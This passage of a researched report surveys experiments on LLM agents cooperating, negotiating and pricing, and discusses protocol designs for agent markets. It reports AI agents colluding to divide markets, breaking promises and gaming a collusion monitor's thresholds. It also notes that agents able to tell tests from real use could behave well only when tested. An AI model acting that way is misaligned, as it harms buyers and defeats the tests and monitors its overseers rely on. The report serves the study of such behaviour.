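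Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the pure payoff maximizers always took over.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

Agents can also bind themselves through a third party without revealing their strategies. A mediator is a trusted program with a public plan, and each player can let it choose their move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other then earns 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by choosing their own move. The mediator has the same effect as the exact-copy program, but nobody has to compare code.

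An enforceable contract changes the payoffs. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 3, the defector's payoff falls from 5 to 2 and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 3. Cooperating is then best whatever the other player does.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two mechanisms with repetition and reputation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, in every combination. Each was told to maximize its own points.

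With repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of playing together again after each round. With reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw each new partner's record. With mediators or contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, the agents voted, and they played under the winning proposal. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users move to the models that earn the most.

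| Mechanism | Average score | Score after users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, including records of past partners** | 0.23 | – |
| **Reputation, partner's own record only** | 0.32 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms, at least if players see enough of each other's past moves and are likely enough to play again. The differences in the table therefore reflect how well the models used the mechanisms. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which lowered mediation's score until users had abandoned those two models.

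The advantage of mediators over repetition and the gap between the two forms of reputation are both within the reported uncertainty. It is much clearer that models defected when there was no mechanism and that reputation helped least. With reputation, models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

Contracts produced the highest average score, but the scores were uneven. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Payments under the contracts make this possible. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The experiment assumed that enforcement was free and perfect.

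### Contracts in code and in plain language

In *CoopEval*, a contract was a list of payments for particular actions. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), agents had to agree on something closer to a plan. Two copies of the same model cross a board of colored squares, and each move uses up a chip of the matching color. A player that reaches the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left. Otherwise it earns nothing. One player starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue.

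The players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but these promises aren't binding. Across six models, players failed to keep 32% of their promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. In some of these cases, the player had run out of chips.

In two of the treatments, the players could first negotiate a contract that listed the squares they would pay for. In one, a judge model turned the agreement into structured data, which both players approved, and software made the payments automatically. In the other, the agreement stayed in plain language, and the judge reread the negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move.

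| Boards on which each player needs the other's chips | Both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| **No contract** | 61% |
| **Contract compiled to code** | 79% |
| **Contract in plain language** | 46% |

Plain-language contracts did worse than no contract. They covered about as many squares as coded contracts did, roughly 2.6 per game, but the players needed four and had to trade for the rest. Players with plain-language contracts proposed only 1.4 further deals per game, compared with 3.0 for those with coded ones, and they cited the contract more often when refusing a trade. An incomplete contract can therefore do harm if agents treat it as complete.

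On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and left the stronger player's about the same. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to identify how a contract could open a shorter route for the stronger player. Most models played each board only once per treatment, and the same judge model handled every contract. A better judge might narrow the gap between coded and plain-language contracts.

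### When agents see only how similar they are

Agents may know something about each other's strategies without being able to read them. Two agents that run on the same model, for example, can expect to make similar choices. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar they were to their opponent, on a scale from 0 to 100%, before they played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

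Without a score, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. Six of those eight always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with the full switch happening somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, then went back to defecting as the score rose further.

Kundu and colleagues model this reasoning. Suppose two agents are cooperating, and one believes that if it switched to defection, the other would too with probability b. With the payoffs used above, switching earns 1 with probability b and 5 otherwise. The average is 5 − 4b, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if b is above one half. Many decision theorists reject this argument because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, and GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason as they do.

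The models behaved much the same whether they were told the score came from moral dilemmas, personality tests or difficult exam questions. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated a score based on coin tosses or dice as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. An opponent could exploit most of these models by showing them a false score.

The researchers also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers. With scores based on moral or personality questions, the models captured about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with only 2% for scores based on exam questions. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's exam answers and reasoning, they captured 62% of the gain, although their answers had little in common. Kundu and colleagues rank the best of these results alongside those for mediators and contracts in *CoopEval*.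 This comparison favors similarity scores because their results come only from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where models in *CoopEval* did best, while the *CoopEval* results are averages over four games.

A similarity score can give even a purely selfish agent a reason to cooperate, but only if the score depends on what the agent is about to do. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), players submit strategies and then see a number measuring how different the strategies are. A player who switches to a strategy that defects changes that number, so the other player can respond. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, the score was fixed before the game, so an agent could defect without changing it.

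Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can always change their actions without changing what the other sees, the pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes are the same as if neither could see anything. In their simulations of eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation generally rose as the programs had more information about each other. They also apply the theorem to agents that others know only from tests. Testing deters defection only if the agent can't tell a test from a real encounter, because otherwise it can behave well in the test and defect afterward.

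## Designing interaction protocols for deployed agents

The interaction protocol for agents that trade or negotiate sets who may act when, what is binding, and what each party can see. Its designer, which may be a marketplace, a regulator or a company that connects its agents to suppliers, first has to decide whose cooperation the protocol should support. If two companies' agents share a warehouse, fast reactions and visible actions help each company catch and respond to broken promises. The same features would help those agents keep prices high at customers' expense if they were setting prices instead.

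Suppose a seller earns an extra $100 an hour by undercutting its rival until the rival responds. If the rival reprices once a day, the seller can earn up to $2,400 extra. If the rival responds within a minute, the seller earns less than $2. A designer who wants sellers to compete needs undercutting to stay profitable for a while, but one who wants partners to keep a bargain needs cheating to become unprofitable almost at once. Many markets include both competitors and partners, so the designer can set different rules for each relationship. A buyer and its supplier can share delivery records in real time, while competing suppliers cannot see each other's offers or sales.

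### Four choices and their costs

If sellers make offers one after another, the fastest may win because some buyers take the first acceptable proposal. A later seller also has an advantage, because it can slightly undercut the prices it has seen. A designer can remove both advantages by collecting all the offers before showing any of them. This also helps buyers, because competing sellers usually charge less when they set prices simultaneously than when one sets its price first. But agents then can't build on each other's proposals, which matters when they bargain over several issues. Simultaneous moves also don't prevent collusion in a repeated market. The Q-learning sellers that Calvano and colleagues studied moved simultaneously, as did the language models in Lee's experiment.

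A common limit on how often sellers may reprice prevents any seller from using faster repricing to coerce its rivals, but it also leaves prices out of date when costs or demand change. It is less clear whether sellers should all reprice at the same time. In simulations, having sellers reprice at independent times did little to lower prices when they could see each other's current prices, and the Australian and German petrol rules differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

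A binding offer lets the other side plan, but gives it a free option. Suppose a seller binds itself for a day to supply 100 units at $10, and by evening the market price is equally likely to be $8 or $12. The buyer accepts if the price is $12 and buys elsewhere if it is $8. The seller forgoes $200 half the time and gains nothing otherwise, so the offer costs it $100 on average. A shorter deadline reduces this cost but favors agents that can evaluate offers quickly. Longer commitments can help one side coerce the other if only that side makes them, or cause a clash if both do. A designer can avoid a clash by making commitments binding only once both sides have agreed to them, as with an ordinary contract.

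Partners need to see who did what soon enough to respond. Competing sellers can often manage with data on their own sales and a delayed market average. Current prices are hard to hide from rivals, though, because customers need them and a rival can pose as a customer. A long public record lets opponents study an agent's habits, although no-swap-regret learning limits what they can gain. Some information, such as an agent's minimum price, shouldn't reach the other side at all. Models sometimes disclose that price, so a designer could leave it out of the prompt and have ordinary software block any deal below it.

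| Choice | Expected effect | Strength of evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collect offers and open them together** | Nobody can react to a rival's offer | Strong in theory, few tests with language models | Agents can't improve on each other's proposals |
| **Give all sellers the same repricing limit** | No seller can coerce slower rivals | Moderate: a model and one petrol market | Prices lag behind costs, and equally fast sellers can still collude |
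| **Let sellers reprice at independent times** | Less accidental coordination | Weak: simulations only | Little effect if sellers see current prices |
| **Make offers binding until a short deadline** | Agents can rely on an offer | Strong in theory | Fast agents gain an advantage |
| **Show partners each other's actions promptly** | Cheating stops paying sooner | Strong in theory, moderate in experiments | Competing sellers can use the same record |
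| **Delay or average the prices rivals see** | Sellers find undercutting harder to punish | Mixed: large effects in some simulations, small in others | Buyers lose if they also see less |
| **Penalize collusion from outside** | Collusion pays less | One experiment with a large effect | Agents adapt to the detector |

### Sealed offers that open later

Suppose sellers A and B compete for a repair job, and the lowest price wins. The buyer could show A's price to B before the deadline. A can prevent this by sending a hash of its offer in place of the offer itself. A hash is a short string that a standard program computes from any text. Anyone who has the text can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly find a different text that produces the same hash.

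1. The buyer sends both sellers a reference number for the job and two deadlines: noon for sealed offers and 12:05 for opening them.
2. A decides to charge $840 and draws a long random number. It hashes the reference number, its own name, the price and the random number together, then signs the hash and sends it.
3. B does the same with a price of $870.
4. At noon, the buyer stops accepting hashes and sends both sellers the full list.
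5. The sellers disclose their prices and random numbers. The buyer recomputes each hash and rejects any offer that doesn't match.
6. A wins, and the buyer signs a contract at $840.

Each seller must fix its price before it can see the other's, and can't change it afterward. The buyer doesn't know A's price before noon, so it can't leak it. An offer that arrives at 11:59 counts as much as one that arrived an hour earlier.

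Without the random number, B could find A's price by hashing every whole-dollar price up to $2,000 and comparing the results with A's hash. Including the seller's name stops B from copying A's hash, waiting for A to reveal its price and random number, and then presenting them as its own.

The last seller to open its offer may already know the other's price. If B opens first, A learns that it could have won at $869. It might then refuse to open its offer, hoping the buyer will start again. The buyer can remove this motive by announcing in advance that there will be no second round. If A still refuses, its offer lapses, B gets the job at $870, and the buyer pays $30 more than if A had opened its offer.

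That rule isn't enough if A can enter under two names. A could seal one offer at $840 and another at $865, then open only the higher one after seeing B's $870. To prevent this, the buyer can demand a deposit with each sealed offer and keep it if the seller doesn't open that offer. Here the deposit would have to exceed $25, the extra A earns by choosing which offer to open. But a crashed program looks the same as a refusal, so honest sellers need enough time to try again.

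If the same sellers compete every week, opening all the offers publicly would let a cartel see which member had tried to undercut the others. The sellers can instead open their offers to the buyer alone. The buyer then publishes only the winning price and its random number, and each loser can check that the winning hash was on the list and that the winning price was lower than its own. This also removes the advantage of opening last, unless the buyer leaks prices during those five minutes. A cartel could still see a successful undercut, and sealing offers doesn't stop sellers from agreeing on prices beforehand.

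### Trading in short batches

Frequent batch auctions apply a similar idea to financial exchanges, most of which process orders one at a time as they arrive. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed that exchanges instead collect orders and clear them together at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second.

Suppose a dealer offers shares at $100.01, and news then raises their value to $100.10. On a continuous exchange, the dealer races to withdraw the offer while other traders race to accept it. A trader who accepts before the dealer withdraws gains 9 cents per share at the dealer's expense. Dealers cover these losses by offering everyone slightly worse prices.

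In a batch auction, the exchange waits until the interval ends, then executes every trade at the single price where supply meets demand. The dealer usually has time to withdraw the old offer. If it doesn't, the traders who want the shares have to outbid each other, which pushes the price toward $100.10. With intervals of a tenth of a second, a trader that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than the dealer benefits only if the news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, which happens about one time in a thousand.

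There is good evidence that speed races are costly. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) found that six firms accounted for more than 80% of race wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest price step, but they estimated the total at around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. They projected that a market design without these races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%, though they did not measure the effect of an actual switch to batch auctions.

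Evidence on batch auctions is mixed. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) cites research on the German electricity market which found that batch auctions would reduce trading volume but produce more accurate prices and lower trading costs. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reviews evidence from Taiwan's stock exchange, which replaced batch auctions with continuous trading in 2020. Liquidity and price efficiency improved for small and medium-sized companies, but the fastest traders benefited most, and individual investors' losses on smaller companies' shares grew. The switch is weak evidence about very short batches, because the 5-second intervals Taiwan had adopted by 2014 were still 50 times as long as the interval Budish and colleagues suggested.

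European batch venues have grown, but they rely heavily on continuous markets for prices. Aldridge cites a 2019 review by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, which found that 99.9% of orders in these auctions took their price from elsewhere. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) reports that batch auctions gained activity between 2022 and 2025 as continuous trading on public order books declined. It also stresses the drawbacks for traders, who have to wait and can't be sure their orders will go through. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), major exchanges had not adopted the proposal, though some had tested related ideas.

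Aldridge opposes batches as a general replacement for continuous trading but is affiliated with a company developing a competing design. The case for batches seems stronger to me where language-model agents buy ordinary services, because the agents' response times can differ by seconds while a reasonable price rarely changes within a minute.

The operator must also be neutral, because grouping trades doesn't protect anyone if the operator can trade on what it sees. Ethereum, a public blockchain, groups transactions into a block every 12 seconds, but trades in the same block don't all execute at a common price. As Aldridge explains, whoever builds the block can see the pending trades and choose their sequence. The builder can buy just before a customer does, let the customer's purchase push the price up, and sell immediately afterward.

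### Why a platform may want fast, committed sellers

A marketplace able to impose rules like these may profit more from imposing the opposite. Brown and MacKay extend their model of coercive pricing to a platform that chooses how fast one seller can react to the other and how long that seller's program stays locked in. The platform earns a commission on profits and also gives some weight to buyers' interests, since unhappy buyers might leave.

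If the platform values a dollar of benefit to buyers at least as much as a dollar of profit, it gives neither seller an advantage and prices stay at the ordinary competitive level. If it values buyers' benefit half as much as profit, it chooses a speed of 0.23 and a commitment of 0.71, where a speed of 1 is an instant reaction and a commitment of 1 is a program that never changes. If it values buyers' benefit a quarter as much, it chooses full commitment and a speed slightly above one half. A platform that ignores buyers raises the speed only to about 0.8, because maximum coercion would reduce the sellers' joint profit.

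A platform that sells its own products on the site has a stronger reason to make itself fast. If it gives full weight to its own sales profit, half weight to buyers and none to anything else, it chooses to react instantly with a commitment of only about 0.05. If it gives buyers no weight either, it chooses maximum speed and maximum commitment. A platform that favored the slower seller would give the fast one commitment but little speed, since the slower seller gains by following a committed price leader.

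These settings show why a marketplace can be a poor choice of regulator. If its customers are unlikely to leave, it can soften competition by offering fast repricing tools to some sellers, without asking anyone to coordinate. The model has two sellers and assumes that commissions don't distort prices, so the settings aren't a guide to any real marketplace.

### A ban in the prompt or penalties from outside

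A designer could also tell agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with outside enforcement in a market with two firms and two goods. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, in same-model and mixed pairs. The firms could collude by dividing the market, so that each dominated one good. The researchers scored every run from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms went beyond the specialization and concentration expected in the Nash equilibrium.

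In one version, each firm's prompt included fixed text prohibiting collusion and market division. In another, a separate program monitored quantities and market shares. When these crossed set thresholds, it issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and, as a last resort, a suspension. Firms could earn credits against their fines by returning to competitive behavior. The table shows the results of 90 runs per version.

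| | No rule | Ban in the prompt | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with a score of 3 or 4** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Runs with a score of 4 (severe)** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings of models. The ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms scored higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the threat of penalties alone didn't stop firms from breaking the rules.

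The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fines. Firms under enforcement also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, while firms under the ban kept seeing the same text. Those notices might have changed behavior even without fines.

The score also misses some collusion because it depends on how the firms divide output, not how much they produce. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based their market on one by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which the price of each good is 100 minus half its total output. Each firm makes one good at a cost of 40 per unit and the other at 50. In the Nash equilibrium, each good sells for about 63. If both firms cut their output of both goods by a quarter, the price rises to 72.50 and each firm's profit rises by 10%, but the collusion score stays at 0.

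A fine of 35% of the round's profit would cancel that gain if the program caught the firms in at least 26% of rounds. The program looks for synchronized changes in output, so it might catch them, but firms that cut output gradually could be harder to detect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Regulators should therefore check prices and total output as well as the measures that trigger fines.

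### What current agent protocols fix

Developers increasingly connect agents through shared standards. Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent, or A2A, lets one agent delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains its current version. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases that agents make for their users. The table compares the rules that matter most in a negotiation.

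| | A2A | MCP | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Turn order** | The task's status shows when the client must reply | The client asks, and the server answers or requests more input | The merchant signs a checkout, the agent submits an approval, and the merchant accepts or rejects it |
| **Deadlines for offers** | Left to developers | Left to developers | Advance approvals should expire as soon as the task allows |
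| **Binding acceptance** | A "completed" task is not a contract | Left to developers | Signed approvals and receipts |
| **Records** | Task history | Left mostly to developers | Signed evidence, but no rules for keeping it or settling disputes |

An A2A task ends when its status becomes completed, failed, canceled or rejected, and any later message to it produces an error. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* applies the same rule to agents that try to subscribe to updates from a finished task. These rules stop either side from reopening a task, but no task status means "offer" or "acceptance", so two companies could disagree about whether "completed" meant that they had a deal or only that the talks had ended.

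A2A's technical settings can also affect who has the advantage. By default, a client that sends a message waits until the other agent finishes or needs input. With this setting, a buyer that contacts sellers one at a time hears from each before it asks the next, so it should turn the setting off and request all the offers at once. Clients can check for updates periodically or receive them immediately. An agent that checks once a minute learns of a change 30 seconds late on average, which gives a faster rival time to react first.

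The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol hides each agent's model, memory and plans from other agents. Agents therefore can't use it to read each other's strategies or to find out that an owner has replaced a partner's model. They can look up past dealings, because the protocol includes an operation for listing tasks.

MCP's July 2026 version removed sessions, so each request is now handled independently of earlier ones. To link a request to an earlier offer, a server can issue an identifier that the agent must send back with its next request. Developers therefore have to build the memory that reputations and punishments depend on. The same version began phasing out MCP's built-in Logging feature, so anyone who may need to prove what happened should keep a separate record.

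AP2 goes furthest toward binding decisions. The user can approve a particular purchase or set limits in advance and let the agent approve purchases within them. AP2 documentation calls the advance limits an "open" mandate and the final approval a "closed" one. Ordinary code checks the approval, so manipulating a language model can't bypass the limits at this stage. AP2 uses hashes to tie each payment to a specific checkout. It also requires a signature method that includes randomness, which keeps outsiders from guessing the checkout's contents, much as the random number does in the sealed offers.

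An agent that has presented an open mandate must not present another until it receives a rejection. This prevents the agent from buying several times on one approval. But the main specification sets no time limit for the merchant's reply, so a slow merchant could keep the agent from buying elsewhere. A merchant that has to check the user's limits may also learn them, which would help it in later dealings with the same buyer.

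These protections are optional in some systems. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) activates AP2 mandates only if both the business and the platform support them. AP2 also doesn't cover bargaining before checkout or delegation from one shopping agent to another.

Coinbase's x402 standard, which Aldridge describes, has a simpler order of moves. A server responds to a request with its payment terms, the client signs a payment, and the server delivers after the payment settles. The buyer therefore bears the risk of a bad delivery. The buyer can limit that risk by making small purchases and leaving after the first bad one, as long as the seller values its future business. Aldridge also points out that none of the standards for tools, payment and identity determines who gets a scarce resource when many agents want it.

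### Adding negotiation rules to A2A

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes message formats that supply some of the missing rules. In the bargaining format, every offer has a turn number, the deadline can't change, and an acceptance must identify the offer it accepts. A program between the agents returns messages that break the rules and flags suspicious ones, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the last. The sealed-bid format includes a hash and a random number, but it also sends the bid itself to the auctioneer, so bidders still have to trust the auctioneer not to leak it.

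The bargaining format was tested with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A twice as much as B, and the other valued B twice as much as A. Splitting both goods evenly therefore gave them only 75% of the joint value they could get if each took all of the good it preferred. The table shows the results of 30 negotiations for each combination of model and rules.

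| Rules | Llama 3.1: agreements | Llama 3.1: value captured in agreements | Llama 4: agreements | Llama 4: value captured in agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Free conversation** | 90% | 75.3% | 93.3% | 76.1% |
| **Message format** | 100% | 75.8% | 100% | 83.5% |
| **Message format and checks** | 100% | 78.2% | 100% | 82.8% |

The format's effect on agreement was smaller than it looks. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three failed conversations between Llama 3.1 agents and found that two had ended in agreements their software missed. The checks made Llama 3.1's results more consistent, reducing their standard deviation from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points. For Llama 4 it fell only from 6.6 to 5.8, which could easily be due to chance. The deals were still well short of the best available, because a message can follow every rule and still contain a poor offer.

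When three agents had to divide five jobs, they reached agreement in only one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao found that their software had not varied the instructions as planned, so this result can't show whether a message format helps larger groups.

One experiment used a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. The bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, and the one with the highest value won all 30 auctions with each model. The winning Llama 4 agent bid exactly 90 every time. The winning Llama 3.1 agent did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

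These errors were harmless because the next bidder valued the item at only 65. A bid of 75 would have lost a profitable purchase to a rival bidding 85, and a bid of 100 against a rival bidding 95 would have meant paying 95 for an item worth 90. A company that changes the model behind its agent could introduce such errors without changing the protocol or the results of easy auctions. It should test the new model in close auctions before deploying it.
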